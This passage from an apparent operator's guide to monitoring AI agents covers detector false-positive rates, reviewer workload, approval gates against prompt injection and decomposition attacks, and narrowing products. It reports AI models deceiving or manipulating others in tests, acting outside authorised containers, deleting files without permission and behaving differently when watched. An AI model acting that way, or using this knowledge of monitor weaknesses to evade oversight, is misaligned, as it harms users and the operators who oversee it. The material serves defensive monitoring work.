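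The detectors also flagged many refusals. The researchers cut harmful traces off with a refusal at the first harmful step. With most models, detectors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these traces because of something earlier in the trace. The detector that judged content usually gave the refusal itself one of its highest scores, apparently because the agent named the crime it was refusing to help with. The researchers count these flags as false, since the agent did nothing harmful. An operator may still want to record them, because repeated attempts are evidence about the account, but a reviewer shouldn't have to examine each one.

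### Too many flags for a small team

The results in the table are for detectors allowed to flag up to 10% of innocent traces. With 50,000 conversations a day, that would mean up to 5,000 false flags. The 10% rate is nearly 80 times the 0.13% limit that one reviewer could handle in the earlier example. With a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of the three main Gemma detectors and the two kinds of attack had no usable threshold.

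This happens because the detectors score each message from 1 to 10. If a detector gives 5% of innocent traces the maximum score, even the strictest threshold flags all of them. The operator can only accept a 5% false-positive rate or switch the detector off. A second detector that checks the flagged traces could reduce the number of false positives, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

An operator with few agent runs can tolerate a higher false-positive rate. If reviewing a trace takes ten minutes, one person with six hours can review 36 a day. At a false-positive rate of 10%, 360 innocent runs would produce enough flags to fill that day. A small business tool might have no more runs than that a day, though its reviewer would have no time for anything else. With 5,000 runs a day, the rate would have to be about 0.7% or lower to keep false flags within the reviewer's capacity.

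Real traffic may produce fewer false flags than the benchmark, particularly because most real tool results contain no planted instructions. It could also produce more, since customers do things that no benchmark includes. To show with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is below 0.13%, an operator would need to run the detector on about 2,300 innocent traces without getting a flag.

The operator should also check that the detector is producing scores. One model in the study used up its output on reasoning before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. Its AUC was 0.500 with this fault and 0.967 without it. The fault also reduced the number of distinct scores from 303 to 10, and an engineer can notice that drop without knowing which traces are harmful.

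Monitoring also takes much more computing if the detector rereads earlier messages. If a trace has 30 messages of 500 tokens each, a detector that reads every message once processes 15,000 tokens. One that rereads the entire trace after each message processes 232,500, more than 15 times as many. A small team could have the detector reread the entire trace only before the agent does something hard to reverse.

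The benchmark is good evidence that the question a detector is given matters, but weaker evidence of how accurate the detector would be in a real product. One model wrote all the traces, and language models decided where the harm began in the split tasks. A model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 traces. The main tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to the detector. People trying to steal money from a real service will keep changing their methods, so these results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy.

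### Making the product narrower

An operator that can't monitor everything its system does can restrict what the system does. This brings the operator closer to the position of the DNA supplier, because it can write down what the product is for. For example, a company that sells a bookkeeping assistant for small businesses can have its first detector check whether a request concerns bookkeeping, which is much easier than judging whether the request is harmful. If the detector wrongly rejects a request, the user sees a message explaining what the product does and can rephrase, so nobody needs to review the request.

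| Restriction | What it prevents | What innocent users lose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, with a form for the user to fill in | Most requests that have nothing to do with the product | Unusual but legitimate requests | A user can type a different request into one of the fields |
| Limited tools, such as drafting emails but not sending them | Harmful actions by the agent | The time the agent would have saved | The user can copy the draft and send it |
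| Limits on recipients or payments | Large-scale abuse | Newsletters and other bulk work | Slow abuse, or abuse spread over several accounts |
| The user's approval before an irreversible action | Many actions that planted text has caused | Some time and attention | An abuser approves their own attack |
| Staff approval before an irreversible action | Attacks that a reviewer can recognise | Speed, especially at night | The action may look harmless to the reviewer |

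Asking the user for approval helps against prompt injection because the user never wanted the planted action. The approval screen has to show exactly what will happen, such as "send 14 invoices to this address", since a summary written by the misled agent might hide the problem. A person who has approved 30 harmless steps will probably approve the next without reading it, so the agent should ask only before it sends, pays, deletes or publishes something.

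This safeguard does almost nothing against a decomposition attack, where the user wants the harmful action. Staff approval can work against both, but it uses the same scarce hours as reviewing flags. If customers ask the agent to send 100 bulk emails a day and checking each takes five minutes, approvals alone take more than eight hours a day. Holding only the emails that a detector has flagged takes less staff time. It also gives the detector and the reviewer more time to work, because a held email can't do harm until someone releases it.

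Redesigning an agent can reduce the danger from planted text without requiring a person to approve its actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues in which one model plans the task without reading what the tools return, and a second model reads those results but makes no decisions. A planted instruction therefore can't easily change the plan, although false information could still spoil the result. The agent is also less flexible, because a customer couldn't simply tell it to read a colleague's email and do whatever the colleague asks.

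Narrowing a product can cost more than monitoring it, and an operator can compare the two with rough figures. Suppose 200 customers use bulk sending, each pays $20 a month, and half of them would leave without it. Removing the feature would lose the operator $2,000 a month. If bulk sending produces 20 flags a day and each costs $2.50 to review, monitoring costs $1,500 a month. The feature is then worth keeping only if the misuse that still gets through does less than $500 of harm a month, which is what a single scam costs its victims in the earlier example.

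The calculation leaves out what innocent users lose. A refugee who relies on a general assistant for letters, translations and advice about forms gets much less from a product that does only one of these. The calculation may also overstate the benefit of restrictions, because some abusers will move to another service. Restrictions are therefore easiest to justify on actions, where the operator's own system would do the damage, and harder on ordinary writing. An operator can start with read-only tools and low limits, then relax these restrictions for established accounts, which also limits the harm a new, anonymous account can do.

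### When nobody is misusing the system

An agent can also do something harmful that nobody asked for. In early 2026, Anthropic judged this risk to be low but not negligible for its models, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In some tests where researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective, it seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. The settings were artificial, and Anthropic has since released newer models. In September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter in which the US congressman complained that Anthropic hadn't told him how often models it used internally had acted outside their authorised containers (the isolated environments meant to confine them).

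Detectors that judge actions are useful here too, because there is no malicious request to find, only the agent's behaviour. A capable model may also behave differently if it recognises that someone is monitoring it, so the operator shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

The response is different because no user is to blame. Banning the account would leave the same model running for everyone else. The operator should instead remove the tool involved, return to an earlier model or stop the agent, and should also report the behaviour to the model provider.

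Counting flags per account doesn't work either. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission once in 10,000 runs, and customers start 1,000 runs a day. That would cause about three incidents a month, probably in different accounts, and each might look like a customer's mistake. Counting by model version and tool would group them. Kellogg and colleagues' idea of combining errors across tasks fits this problem better than it fits misuse, because here the fault lies in the model.
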